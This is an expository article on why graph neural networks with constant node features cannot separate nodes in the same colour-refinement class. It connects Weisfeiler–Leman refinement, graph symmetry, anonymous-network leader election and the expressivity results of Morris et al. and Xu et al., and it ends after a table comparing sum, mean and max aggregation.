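# Graph neural networks with constant input features: why nodes in one colour class stay identical, and when identifiers or randomness separate them

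## Message passing, colour refinement and symmetry

A graph neural network is a neural network whose input is a graph, meaning a set of objects and the links between them. The objects may be the atoms of a molecule, the users of a social network or the papers in a citation database. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) divides the common tasks into predicting a property of the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, and predicting a property of a single object, such as the research topic of a paper.

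The most popular design is message passing. The network attaches a vector to each object and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of linked objects. The vectors usually start from data about the objects, such as the chemical element of each atom. Some datasets contain no such data, so every object starts from the same vector. Certain objects then keep identical vectors, however many updates the network performs and whatever its weights are. Colour refinement, a graph algorithm from the 1960s, determines which ones.

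### Graphs, multisets and one layer

A graph $G=(V,E)$ here consists of a finite set $V$ of nodes and a set $E$ of undirected edges, each joining two different nodes. The neighbours of a node $v$ are the nodes that share an edge with it. Their set is written $N(v)$, and their number is the degree of $v$. The feature of a node $v$ is a vector $x_v$ of real numbers given as part of the input.

The vectors of a node's neighbours form a multiset, a collection in which repetition counts but order does not. For example, $\{\!\{a,a,b\}\!\}$ equals $\{\!\{a,b,a\}\!\}$ but differs from $\{\!\{a,b\}\!\}$. When all vectors start out equal, two neighbourhoods can at first differ only in the number of copies they contain.

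A message-passing network keeps a vector $h_v^{(t)}$ for every node, beginning with $h_v^{(0)}=x_v$. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer $t$ as two steps, aggregate and then combine:

$$a_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(t)}\big(\{\!\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u\in N(v)\}\!\}\big),\qquad h_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{COMBINE}^{(t)}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\,a_v^{(t)}\big).$$

The aggregation function turns the multiset of neighbours' vectors into one vector, typically using a sum, a mean or a coordinate-wise maximum. The combination function merges the result with the node's own vector. Training adjusts the weights in both. All nodes use the same functions with the same weights, as Grohe (2021) explains in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*.

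A basic version, which Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, take as their starting point, is

$$h_v^{(t)}=\sigma\Big(h_v^{(t-1)}W_1^{(t)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(t-1)}W_2^{(t)}\Big),$$

where $W_1^{(t)}$ and $W_2^{(t)}$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each coordinate separately.

Take a path of five nodes, numbered 1 to 5 in order. Let every feature be 1, let both weights be 1, and let $\sigma$ keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. Each layer then adds the neighbours' numbers to the node's own. The values 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 become 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 after one layer, then 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, then 13, 22, 25, 22, 13. The numbers keep growing, but from the second layer on the pattern of equalities stays the same. The two ends have equal values, nodes 2 and 4 have equal values, and node 3 differs from all the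 others.

For a node-level task, the network computes one output per node from that node's final vector, usually with a small classifier. For a graph-level task, it first combines all the final vectors with a readout, a function that ignores their order. If the readout is a sum, two layers on the path give $5+8+9+8+5=35$ for the whole graph.

### When every node starts from the same vector

In practice, features are constant when a dataset records only links. Researchers call such graphs unlabelled or non-attributed. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *On Positional and Structural Node Features for Graph Neural Networks*, give the discussion site Reddit as an example. Each graph in the dataset is one thread, each node is a user, and an edge joins two users if one responded to the other's comment. When Xu and colleagues trained networks on graphs of this type, they gave every node the same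 vector. *On the Power of Graph Neural Networks and Feature Augmentation Strategies* (2024) compares five substitutes for features on social networks without them, the simplest of which is the number 1 at every node.

Some social networks do have node features, such as the Bluesky graphs in *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025), where the features come from the text of each user's posts. *GraphBench* also includes datasets for combinatorial problems, such as finding the largest set of nodes with no edge between any two of them, or colouring the nodes with few colours so that neighbours always differ. The edges fully specify these problems, so the 50,000 graphs in each of these datasets have neither node nor edge features.

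Huang and Villar (2022), in *A Short Tutorial on the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test and Its Variants*, mention two ways to present an unlabelled graph to a network. One can set $x_v=1$ at every node, which leaves the nodes anonymous, or give each node a unique identifier. Unlike the constant, identifiers add an arbitrary numbering that the graph does not contain.

Even with a constant input, the edges can shape the node vectors from the first layer on, but how much of the graph's structure the vectors retain depends on the aggregation. Cui and colleagues trained GraphSAGE, a widely used message-passing network, to sort airports into four levels of passenger flow from the network of air routes alone, with a vector of ones at every airport. With mean aggregation, accuracy was 25.0% on the American, Brazilian and European networks, the rate expected from guessing among four equally large classes. The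 mean of identical vectors is that same vector, so all airports stay identical through every layer. Sum aggregation uses the same layer equation but registers how many neighbours a node has, which the mean discards, and it raised accuracy to 55.7%, 61.4% and 45.4%, respectively.

### Colour refinement

Colour refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm or 1-WL, replaces the numbers with exact records, which helps show how much the edges can reveal under the best choice of functions. A "colour" is a name for a group of nodes. On an unlabelled graph, the algorithm runs as follows.

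1. Give every node the same colour.
2. For each node, write down the pair that consists of its current colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours.
3. Give each node a new colour, so that two nodes receive the same new colour exactly when their pairs are equal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round produces no more colours than the round before.

In symbols, round $t$ computes

$$c^{(t)}(v)=\mathrm{HASH}\big(c^{(t-1)}(v),\ \{\!\{c^{(t-1)}(u):u\in N(v)\}\!\}\big),$$

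where HASH assigns a different new colour to each different pair. If the nodes do carry labels, the algorithm starts from those instead, as Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2021) set out in their survey *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*. The resemblance to the layer equation is plain: HASH stands where the aggregation and combination functions stood, and it never maps different inputs to the same output.

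Since each pair includes the node's old colour, two nodes that receive different colours will have different colours in every later round. Refinement can therefore only split the groups of nodes that share a colour. When the splitting stops, these groups are the colour classes of the graph.

On the path of five nodes the run looks like this, with a fresh letter for each new colour.

| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Number of colours |
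|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a | a | a | a | 1 |
| 1 | b | c | c | c | b | 2 |
| 2 | d | e | f | e | d | 3 |
| 3 | g | h | i | h | g | 3 |

In round 1 each end has the pair $(a,\{\!\{a\}\!\})$ and each inner node has $(a,\{\!\{a,a\}\!\})$, so this round groups the nodes by degree. In round 2 the ends have $(b,\{\!\{c\}\!\})$. Nodes 2 and 4 have $(c,\{\!\{b,c\}\!\})$, because each is adjacent to one end, while node 3 has $(c,\{\!\{c,c\}\!\})$. Round 3 changes the letters but not the grouping, so the algorithm stops. The colour classes are $\{1,5\}$ (the two ends), $\{2,4\}$ (their neighbours) and $\{3\}$ (the middle node). The sums produced the same grouping earlier.

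Once the grouping is stable, any two nodes in the same class have the same number of neighbours in each class. On the path, each end has its only neighbour in $\{2,4\}$, nodes 2 and 4 are each adjacent to one end and to node 3, and node 3 has two neighbours in $\{2,4\}$. Arvind, Köbler and colleagues (2015), in *Graph Isomorphism, Color Refinement, and Compactness*, call a partition with this property equitable. Further rounds change nothing, because a round splits a class only if two of its nodes have different neighbour counts.

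Starting from degrees instead of a constant gives the same final classes. It only saves one round, because round 1 from a constant start already separates nodes by degree.

The number of rounds varies widely. On a path of $n$ nodes, the splitting moves inwards from the ends and takes $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$ rounds. No graph needs more than $n-1$ rounds, because each round before the stop adds at least one colour and $n$ nodes can have at most $n$ colours. Some graphs need all $n-1$, and *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement* (Kiefer and de Mel, 2025) lists all of those in which no node has more than four neighbours. A good implementation still finds the colour classes of a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges in time proportional to $(n+m)\log n$.

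Strictly speaking, 1-WL also counts the colours of non-neighbours. Grohe shows that this does not change the colour classes within a single graph. It can matter when comparing nodes of two different graphs, such as two cycles of different lengths.

### Renumbering, symmetry and orbits

A computer stores the nodes of a graph in an arbitrary order. The usual format is the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and a 0 otherwise. The node features are the rows of a second matrix $X$. Renumbering the nodes by a permutation matrix $P$ turns $(A,X)$ into $(PAP^\top,PX)$. The five nodes of the path have 120 possible orderings, which yield 60 different adjacency matrices for the same graph, since reading the path backwards gives the same matrix.

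A sensible function on graphs should respect this. A graph-level function $F$ is invariant if renumbering leaves its output alone, and a node-level function $f$ is equivariant if renumbering the input renumbers the output in the same way:

$$F(PAP^\top,PX)=F(A,X),\qquad f(PAP^\top,PX)=P\,f(A,X).$$

An ordinary neural network that took the matrix $A$ as a list of numbers would have neither property by design; it would have to learn from examples that all 60 matrices of the path should give the same output. Message-passing layers are equivariant by design, and adding a readout makes the output invariant, a standard result that *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) states as a proposition. Renumbering the nodes does not change which vectors are in a node's neighbourhood, a multiset has no order, and every node uses the same functions, so each vector moves with its node.

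An isomorphism from a graph $G$ to a graph $H$ is a one-to-one matching $\varphi$ of their nodes such that an edge joins $u$ and $v$ in $G$ exactly when an edge joins $\varphi(u)$ and $\varphi(v)$ in $H$. An automorphism, or symmetry, is an isomorphism from a graph to itself. The path has two automorphisms, one that leaves every node in place and one that reverses the path. The orbit of a node is the set of nodes that automorphisms can map it to, so the orbits of the path are $\{1,5\}$, $\{2,4\}$ and $\{3\}$. In a cycle, rotations can map any node to any other, so all the nodes form a single orbit.

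Every orbit lies inside one colour class. At the start all nodes have the same colour. Suppose that after some round an automorphism $\varphi$ maps every node to a node of the same colour. Since $\varphi$ also maps the neighbours of $u$ onto the neighbours of $\varphi(u)$, the two nodes have the same multiset of neighbour colours, and the next round gives them equal colours again. If two nodes have different final colours, then no automorphism maps one to the other. Equal final colours do not prove that such an automorphism exists, because a colour class may contain several orbits.

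Nodes can therefore share a colour class for two different reasons. Nodes 1 and 5 of the path share one because they lie in the same orbit. They are interchangeable, so any equivariant function of the unlabelled graph must give them the same output, and colour refinement is right to give them the same colour. Such pairs are common in real data. For example, two Reddit users who each interacted only with the person who opened a thread are interchangeable in the graph of that thread. Only information from outside the graph, such as an arbitrary number on each node, can separate them.

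Two nodes in the same colour class but in different orbits differ structurally, and colour refinement fails to detect the difference. In an example from Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, a graph consists of a triangle and a separate 4-cycle. All seven nodes receive the same colour, although no automorphism maps a triangle node to a 4-cycle node. The difference is present in the edges, so a stronger procedure can detect it without adding anything to the input.

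How often colour classes differ from orbits depends on the kind of graph. On trees, which have no cycles, they always coincide, as Arvind and colleagues note; the path is one example. In a graph chosen uniformly at random from all graphs on $n$ nodes, with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows, every node has its own colour after two rounds, so each colour class and each orbit is a single node. On regular graphs, where all nodes have the same degree, colour refinement keeps all nodes in one class, whatever their orbits are.

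For a given graph, it can be hard to tell whether two nodes in one colour class are interchangeable or merely look alike to colour refinement. Graphs whose colour classes coincide with their orbits are called refinable graphs. Bhattacharjee, Panse and Sarma (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Tinhofer Graphs*, know of no algorithm that recognises them in polynomial time, meaning within a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the graph's size. Computing the colour classes takes a fraction of a second on most graphs, but determining whether two nodes in one class are interchangeable may take much longer.

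## Identical processors and colour refinement, 1968 to 1992

Researchers studying computer networks met the same obstacle decades earlier. Many tasks in a network, such as counting its processors, become easy once a single processor coordinates the others. The leader election problem is to choose that processor. Every processor must stop in one of two states, "leader" or "not leader", and exactly one must stop as leader. The hard case is an anonymous network, where all processors run the same program, start in the same state and have no names.

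*Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, by Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, presents a basic model in which one function takes a processor's state and the multiset of its neighbours' states and returns the processor's next state. This is the layer equation of a message-passing network, except that the states can be anything and the function can be arbitrarily complicated. A message-passing network with constant input features can therefore do only what these processors can do. Two papers proved this limit directly for neural networks in 2018.

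### No leader on a ring

Dana Angluin published the founding impossibility proof in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980). *Leader Election*, a chapter of course notes, gives the simplest version of the proof, for a ring of $n$ processors that work in synchronous rounds.

The proof is by induction on rounds. At the start, all processors hold the same state $s_0$. Suppose they all hold the same state $s_{k-1}$ after $k-1$ rounds. In round $k$ they all send the same messages, receive the same messages and carry out the same deterministic computation, so they all end the round in the same state $s_k$. If one processor enters the state "leader", the others enter it in the same round, so the election fails for $n>1$. The argument holds for any amount of memory and any number of rounds, even if the program contains the value of $n` or each processor can tell its clockwise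 neighbour from the other one.

*Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, by Itai and Rodeh, recounts Angluin's own argument, which used a ring of four in which opposite processors always hold the same state. This is a weaker claim than the synchronous proof makes, because Angluin's argument does not assume that all processors act at once. If a scheduler wakes one processor at a time, the order of waking can break a tie, and two linked processors can then elect a leader. On a ring of four, however, the scheduler can wake one processor and then the opposite one. The two are not neighbours, so the second wakes to the same surroundings as the first. The same argument works on every ring of composite length, while an algorithm by Burns and Pachl elects a leader on rings of prime length. A graph neural network updates all its nodes at once, so no order of waking can break ties, and the synchronous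 proof applies to it on rings of every length.

Angluin's theorem also applies to graphs other than rings. A covering is a map from the nodes of a graph $G$ onto the nodes of a graph $H$ that matches the neighbours of each node one-to-one with the neighbours of its image. For example, a 6-cycle covers a triangle by wrapping around it twice. The induction on rounds shows that each processor in $G$ always holds the same state as its image in $H$. If $G$ is connected and $H$ is smaller, every node of $H$ is the image of at least two nodes of $G$, so the processors in $G$ cannot elect a leader. A processor also cannot determine whether it is in the triangle or the 6-cycle.

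Angluin's 1980 paper already used colour refinement to decide whether some graph covers both of two given graphs, as Krebs and Verbitsky point out in *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic* (2014). They also show that separating nodes of two different graphs can take more rounds than separating nodes within one graph. Within one graph of $n$ nodes, $n-1$ rounds suffice, but they construct pairs of $n$-node graphs that need at least $2n-16\sqrt{n}$. A message-passing network needs one layer per round, so for large $n$ it would need almost twice as many layers on these pairs as either graph has nodes.

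### Why a more powerful function does not help

One might hope that some better design than message passing could elect a leader on a ring. It cannot, provided that its output respects renumbering. Let $f$ be any equivariant function, so that $f(PAP^\top,PX)=P\,f(A,X)$ for every permutation matrix $P$. Suppose that an automorphism carries node $u$ to node $v$, and let $P$ be its matrix. An automorphism preserves edges, so $PAP^\top=A$. All features are equal, so $PX=X$. Substituting both gives

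$$f(A,X)=P\,f(A,X).$$

Row $v$ of the right-hand side is row $u$ of $f(A,X)$, so $f$ gives $u$ and $v$ the same output. This derivation uses only the equivariance of $f$, so $f$ may be a network of any depth, an exhaustive search through all subgraphs, or a function that no computer can evaluate.

The outputs at $u$ and $v$ can differ if their input features differ. Then $PX$ no longer equals $X$, and equivariance gives only $f(A,PX)=P\,f(A,X)$, so permuting the features by the automorphism permutes the outputs in the same way. For example, if two linked processors carry the numbers 1 and 2 and the higher number wins, swapping the numbers makes the other processor win. The function is still equivariant, but the numbers determine which processor wins.

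Symmetry does not explain every failed election. By the argument above, election is impossible if every node can be moved by some automorphism. The converse is false, because Boldi and colleagues exhibit a graph with a node that every automorphism leaves in place but that no algorithm can elect. The Frucht graph is an extreme case. It has 12 nodes with three neighbours each, and its only automorphism leaves every node in place, so each node is its own orbit. Yet colour refinement puts all 12 nodes into one colour class, and anonymous processors on this graph stay in identical states forever.

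### Random draws and identifiers

Itai and Rodeh's method, first published in 1981, gives each processor its own source of random numbers. Their simplest algorithm works on a synchronous ring of known size $n$, in phases of $n$ time slots.

1. At first all $n$ processors are active. When $a$ processors are active, each of them becomes a candidate with probability $1/a$.
2. Each candidate sends a signal, which takes exactly $n$ time slots to travel round the ring. By counting signals, every processor obtains the number $c$ of candidates.
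3. If $c=1$, the only candidate becomes the leader. If $c>1$, only the candidates stay active. If $c=0$, the same processors try again.

On a ring of four, the first phase produces exactly one candidate with probability $108/256$, or 42%. The chance of no candidate is 32%, and the chance of several is 26%. A leader emerges after 2.24 phases on average. Itai and Rodeh prove that this average approaches 2.44 as the ring grows. Processors send an average of one signal per phase, so the whole election on a large ring takes about $2.44n$ transmitted bits. The algorithm never elects two leaders. It has no guaranteed finishing time, but the probability that it runs forever is zero.

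The program must contain $n$ because each phase has to last exactly one trip round the ring. Itai and Rodeh prove that if the processors know nothing about $n$, no randomised algorithm that halts can find the size of every ring with any fixed positive probability of being right. Suppose there were one. On a ring of three, some finite run of random draws with positive probability leads the processors to halt with the answer 3. A very long ring contains many separate stretches of processors, and as the ring grows, the probability that at least one stretch repeats those draws approaches 1. Processors there then also halt with the answer 3, before any signal from further away can arrive.

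An approximate size is enough, however. If the program contains a number $N$ with $N\le n<2N$, a signal that travels $2N-1$ steps visits every processor but does not complete a second lap. Itai and Rodeh use this to build algorithms that elect a leader and then measure the ring. The upper bound on $n$ cannot be raised, because a ring of $2N$ processors covers a ring of $N$, so an algorithm that halts and always gives the correct size on the shorter ring cannot do so on the longer one.

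Unique identifiers remove this difficulty. *Leader Election* describes an algorithm in which each processor sends its identifier clockwise and passes on only identifiers larger than any it has seen so far. Only the largest identifier travels all the way around the ring, and the processor that gets its own identifier back is the leader. This takes at most $n^2$ messages, and a refined version needs on the order of $n\log n$. The algorithm uses no random draws and does not need the value of $n$.

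Random draws can also serve as identifiers. Boldi and colleagues note that if each of $n$ processors draws a number of random bits proportional to $\log n$, one processor will almost surely have a smaller value than all the others. If 1,000 processors each draw 30 bits, there are 499,500 pairs that could match and about $1.07$ billion possible values, so the probability of any match is below 1 in 2,000. All processors draw in the same way, so on a ring each is equally likely to have the smallest value, even though a single run almost surely singles out one of them.

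### What colour refinement separates

Colour refinement also developed independently in the study of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same up to renumbering. Grohe reports that researchers reinvented it several times. *The Reduction of a Graph to Canonical Form and the Algebra Which Appears Therein*, which Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published in 1968, introduced the two-dimensional version, which colours pairs of nodes rather than single nodes. According to Weisstein's *Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*, the relation to the graph's automorphisms was central to their study.

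On an unlabelled graph, the first colour of a pair $(u,v)$ depends on whether $u$ and $v$ are equal, linked or neither. Each round then collects a multiset containing, for every node $w$, the colours of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ as a pair. The first round therefore counts the common neighbours of $u$ and $v$. Linked nodes have one common neighbour in a triangle and none in a 6-cycle, so 2-WL, unlike colour refinement, separates two triangles from a 6-cycle. Babai and Mathon later extended the method from pairs to $k$-tuples, which gives k-WL.

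Pairs are unnecessary for most graphs. *Random Graph Isomorphism* (Babai, Erdős and Selkow, 1980) analysed a simple procedure on a graph chosen uniformly from all graphs on $n$ nodes. The procedure sorts the nodes by degree and requires the $r$ nodes of largest degree to have distinct degrees, where $r$ is about $3\log_2 n$. It then gives every other node an $r$-bit code recording which of these $r$ nodes are its neighbours, and requires all codes to be distinct. Two rounds of colour refinement capture all of this, since the second round shows which nodes of unique degree are adjacent to each node.

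For large $n$ the procedure fails with probability below $n^{-1/7}$. Almost all of this comes from the degrees, since two of the largest may coincide with probability up to about $n^{-0.15}$. Two given nodes share a code with probability about $n^{-3}$, and there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any two nodes share a code is of order $1/n$. The overall bound shrinks slowly and is still 14% at a million nodes, but the procedure is deliberately crude. For colour refinement run to the end, Babai and colleagues credit Babai and Kučera with a far smaller bound of $c^{-n}$ for some constant $c>1$.

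A uniformly random graph links each node to about half of all the others, which hardly any real network does. Colour refinement works almost as well on sparser random graphs. In *Canonical Labeling of Sparse Random Graphs*, Verbitsky and Zhukovskii survey results showing that it still gives every node its own colour when the average degree is slightly above $\ln n$, or about 14 for a million nodes. Far below that, random graphs contain isolated nodes and small tree-like pieces, many of them interchangeable. Verbitsky and Zhukovskii also examined graphs whose average degree stays bounded as $n$ grows. They kept only the components with more than one cycle and stripped off the attached trees. In what is left, colour refinement typically separates all but a bounded number of nodes, and the exceptions come in pairs that an automorphism exchanges, so no equivariant function could separate them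 either.

### Regular graphs and Cai–Fürer–Immerman pairs

Colour refinement also fails as an isomorphism test on regular graphs. It keeps all nodes of a regular graph in one class, so it gives the same result for any two regular graphs of equal size and degree. Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of two molecules, decaprismane and dodecahedrane. Each has 20 carbon atoms, each with three carbon neighbours. The carbon atoms in decaprismane form two ten-sided rings joined by rungs, while those in dodecahedrane form the corners of a dodecahedron.

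Colour refinement can fail to distinguish two graphs even when the nodes within each graph have different degrees. Sato also gives the example of decalin, whose carbon atoms form two six-sided rings sharing a side, and bicyclopentyl, whose carbon atoms form two five-sided rings joined by a bond. In both molecules, two carbon atoms have three carbon neighbours and eight have two, and the number of atoms of each colour stays the same across the two molecules in every later round.

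A larger $k$ resolves such cases, and in the 1980s no one knew whether 3-WL could distinguish all graphs. Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992) proved in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification* that for every $k$ there are two non-isomorphic graphs that k-WL cannot tell apart, and that the $k$ needed to distinguish all graphs on $n$ nodes grows in proportion to $n$.

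The idea is easiest to see on a ring. Two parallel strands of nodes run around a circle. Joining their ends straight gives two separate rings, while crossing them once gives a single ring of twice the length. A second crossing anywhere undoes the first, so only the parity of the number of crossings matters, and a single crossing has no definite location. Cai, Fürer and Immerman replaced the circle with a highly connected base graph. Each link of the base graph becomes two strands, and each node becomes a small gadget that lets a crossing move from one of its links to another but not disappear. One graph of the pair has no crossing and the other has one. Every small part of the second graph looks like a part of the first, because the crossing can be moved elsewhere. To detect the crossing, k-WL would have to track enough nodes at once to disconnect the base graph, and disconnecting a highly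 connected graph takes more than $k$ nodes.

Starting labels do not overcome the method's limits unless they are nearly unique. 2-WL distinguishes all graphs in which at most three nodes share each label, but Cai and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds when at most four nodes share one. The gadget that replaces a node with three links also has four inner nodes.

These pairs are artificial, and the limitation they show does not apply to many familiar graphs. Grohe notes that 3-WL is always enough to identify a planar graph, which can be drawn without crossing edges, and its orbits. All four carbon skeletons above are planar. However, 3-WL colours triples of nodes, and a graph with 1,000 nodes has a billion triples.

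How much a constant input limits a graph neural network thus depends on the graph. On a dense random graph, it has almost no effect. On the Frucht graph and other regular graphs with little symmetry, a larger $k$ can recover distinctions that message passing misses. On rings, complete graphs and the many real networks in which several leaves share a neighbour, 3-WL fails just as colour refinement does if the task requires different answers for interchangeable nodes.

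## The 2018 proofs that constant inputs leave colour classes intact

The induction proving that anonymous processors stay in identical states applies almost unchanged to neural networks. In 2018, Morris and colleagues published a version for nodes, and Xu and colleagues published one for whole graphs. Both papers also prove the converse, that message-passing networks with suitable weights separate everything that colour refinement separates.

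### Equal colours give equal vectors

A partition refines another if each of its groups lies inside one group of the other. Theorem 1 of Morris and colleagues states that after any number of layers, and for all weights, the partition of the nodes by colour refines their partition by vector. In symbols, for all nodes $u$ and $v$ and all $t\ge 0$,

$$c^{(t)}(u)=c^{(t)}(v)\ \Longrightarrow\ h_u^{(t)}=h_v^{(t)}.$$

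The proof is by induction on $t$. With constant input features, all nodes start with the same colour and the same vector, so the claim holds for $t=0$. Suppose it holds for $t$, and let $u$ and $v$ have the same colour in round $t+1$.

1. HASH never gives one colour to two different pairs. So $u$ and $v$ had the same colour in round $t$, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours.
2. By the induction hypothesis, $h_u^{(t)}=h_v^{(t)}$.
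3. Since the two multisets of colours are equal, one can match the neighbours of $u$ one-to-one with the neighbours of $v$ so that matched nodes have the same colour. By the induction hypothesis, matched nodes also have the same vector. The neighbours of $u$ and $v$ therefore have the same multiset of vectors.
4. AGGREGATE receives the same multiset at both nodes and returns the same result. COMBINE then receives the same two arguments at both nodes, so $h_u^{(t+1)}=h_v^{(t+1)}$.

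Two nodes in one colour class share a colour in every round, so they have equal vectors at every depth, and the final classifier gives them equal outputs. The proof requires nothing of AGGREGATE and COMBINE except that all nodes apply the same ones. No training method or amount of data can therefore produce weights that separate the two nodes.

The theorem also limits shallow networks, because $t$ layers can separate only nodes that $t$ rounds of refinement separate. On a path of 101 nodes, for example, colour refinement needs 50 rounds to finish. A five-layer network can distinguish nodes at distances 0 to 4 from the nearer end, but the remaining 91 nodes all have the same vector.

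Some popular designs differ slightly from the layer equation. Graph convolutional networks divide each message by the square roots of both nodes' degrees. Colour refinement finds the degrees in its first round, so the comparison needs only one extra round of refinement, as Jegelka notes, and the final classes do not change. Graph attention networks weight each message by a number computed from the vectors at the two ends of the edge, and nodes of the same colour have the same vector.

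For whole graphs, Lemma 2 of Xu and colleagues states that if a network gives two graphs different outputs, then colour refinement also distinguishes them, meaning that in some round the graphs contain different numbers of nodes of some colour. This follows by running the induction on both graphs together, which shows that a node's colour determines its vector by the same rule in both. If the graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour, they therefore have the same multiset of final vectors, and the readout gives the same output for both because it ignores order.

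### A triangle and a 4-cycle

We return to the triangle and separate 4-cycle of Morris and colleagues, give all seven nodes the feature 1 and apply the sum layer, with $\sigma$ replacing negative numbers with 0. In the first layer, $W_1=(1,\,-1)$ and $W_2=(0.5,\,1)$ turn the single number into a vector with two coordinates. In later layers, $W_1$ leaves a vector unchanged and $W_2$ swaps its two coordinates. Every node has two neighbours, so the following computation applies to all seven.

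| Layer | Node's own vector | Sum of its neighbours' vectors | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 5) |
| 3 | (4, 5) | (8, 10) | (14, 13) |

All seven nodes get the same output whatever the weights are. If every node holds the vector $x$, the next layer gives every node $\sigma(xW_1+2xW_2)$, so the nodes stay identical however many layers are added. Wider layers do not separate them either, since $x$ can have any number of coordinates. Adding each node's degree to its features also fails to separate them, because every node has degree 2.

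Adding a global readout to each layer is a more substantial change to the design. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) studies networks whose combination function takes a third argument, computed from the multiset of all vectors in the graph. Every node receives the same third argument, so nodes that agreed before still agree. A readout can count nodes, so it can distinguish this graph from a 5-cycle, but not from a 7-cycle, which also has seven nodes with two neighbours each.

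A readout can let a network compute more from the colours without splitting any colour class. Funk and Kojelis build a six-layer network, using only sums, that recognises whether the edges of a directed graph of any size form a strict linear order. It checks the total number of edges and the total number of two-step walks. No formula of two-variable logic with counting expresses the property of being a strict linear order, although that logic separates exactly the same nodes as colour refinement.

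Jegelka describes the obstacle using computation trees. A node's tree has that node at its root and its neighbours as children. Each child has its own neighbours as children, and so on for as many levels as the network has layers. In the example, every node's tree branches in two at every level. A message that goes once round the triangle returns to its origin after three steps, but the vectors do not mark that node as the origin.

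Three of the seven nodes lie in a triangle and four do not. A message-passing network asked to determine which nodes do gives all seven the same answer, so it is right on at most four. But a short program can solve the task from the edges alone by checking whether any two neighbours of a node are linked.

### Networks that match colour refinement

Theorem 2 of Morris and colleagues gives the converse for nodes. For every graph and every number of rounds, there are weights with which two nodes have equal vectors exactly when they have equal colours. The proof constructs these weights layer by layer and keeps the vectors of different colours linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others.

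1. Because of the independence, a weight matrix can convert each vector into a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the node's colour.
2. Summing these lists over a node's neighbours counts the neighbours of each colour.
3. In a graph of $n$ nodes every count is at most $n-1$, so the counts can serve as the digits of one number in base $n$. Different counts give different numbers.
4. Comparing this number with a series of thresholds gives a list of $+1$s and $-1$s. The thresholds lie between consecutive numbers, which makes the new lists linearly independent again.

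On the path of five nodes, the first layer counts one neighbour at each end and two at each inner node. With thresholds 2.5 and 1.5, the ends receive $(-1,-1)$ and the inner nodes $(-1,+1)$. The second layer counts inner neighbours and end neighbours separately. Node 1 has one inner neighbour and no end neighbours, node 2 has one of each, and node 3 has two inner neighbours. The layer combines the two counts into a base-5 number, with inner neighbours as the units digit and end neighbours as the fives digit. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 therefore get 1, 6 and 2, and the colour classes are $\{1,5\}$, $\{2,4\}$ and $\{3\}$.

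This construction chooses weights for one given graph. Xu and colleagues instead state conditions on the network's functions. A function is injective if it never maps different inputs to the same output. They prove in Theorem 3 that if AGGREGATE, COMBINE and the readout are all injective, a network with enough layers distinguishes any two graphs that colour refinement distinguishes. Under these conditions, different colours always give different vectors.

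Different multisets can have the same sum, since $1+4=2+3$. Lemma 5 of Xu and colleagues makes the sum injective by recoding the feature vectors before adding them. Each possible feature value $x$ gets its own number $Z(x)$ from $1,2,3,\dots$ and is recoded as $f(x)=N^{-Z(x)}$, where $N$ is larger than the size of any neighbourhood. With $N=10$, the value $a$ becomes 0.1 and the value $b$ becomes 0.01, so $\{\!\{a,a,b\}\!\}$ gives 0.21 and $\{\!\{a,b,b\}\!\}$ gives 0.12. Each decimal digit is the number of copies of one value in the multiset.

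The node's own vector needs a different weight from its neighbours' vectors. Otherwise a node with value $a$ and one neighbour $b$ would give 0.11, and so would a node with value $b$ and one neighbour $a$. Multiplying the node's own term by $1+\epsilon$ for an irrational $\epsilon$ prevents this, because a change in the node's own value then shifts the total by an irrational amount, and changes among the neighbours can only make up for rational amounts. This leads to the update rule of the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN:

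$$h_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(t)}\big)\,h_v^{(t-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

The recoding has to be learned by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a neural network of several layers. Xu and colleagues show that a single layer without a constant term can fail. For example, the multisets $\{\!\{1,1,1,1,1\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{2,3\}\!\}$ both sum to 5. In each coordinate, a linear map sends all these positive numbers to the same side of zero, so replacing negative numbers with 0 keeps all of them or none, and the sums still agree. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by using a constant term and linearly independent vectors.

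Means and maxima lose information that no recoding can save. The table shows three neighbourhoods made up of the vectors $r=(1,0)$ and $g=(0,1)$.

| Neighbours' vectors | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r,g$ | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| $r,r,g$ | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 1) |
| $r,r,g,g$ | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |

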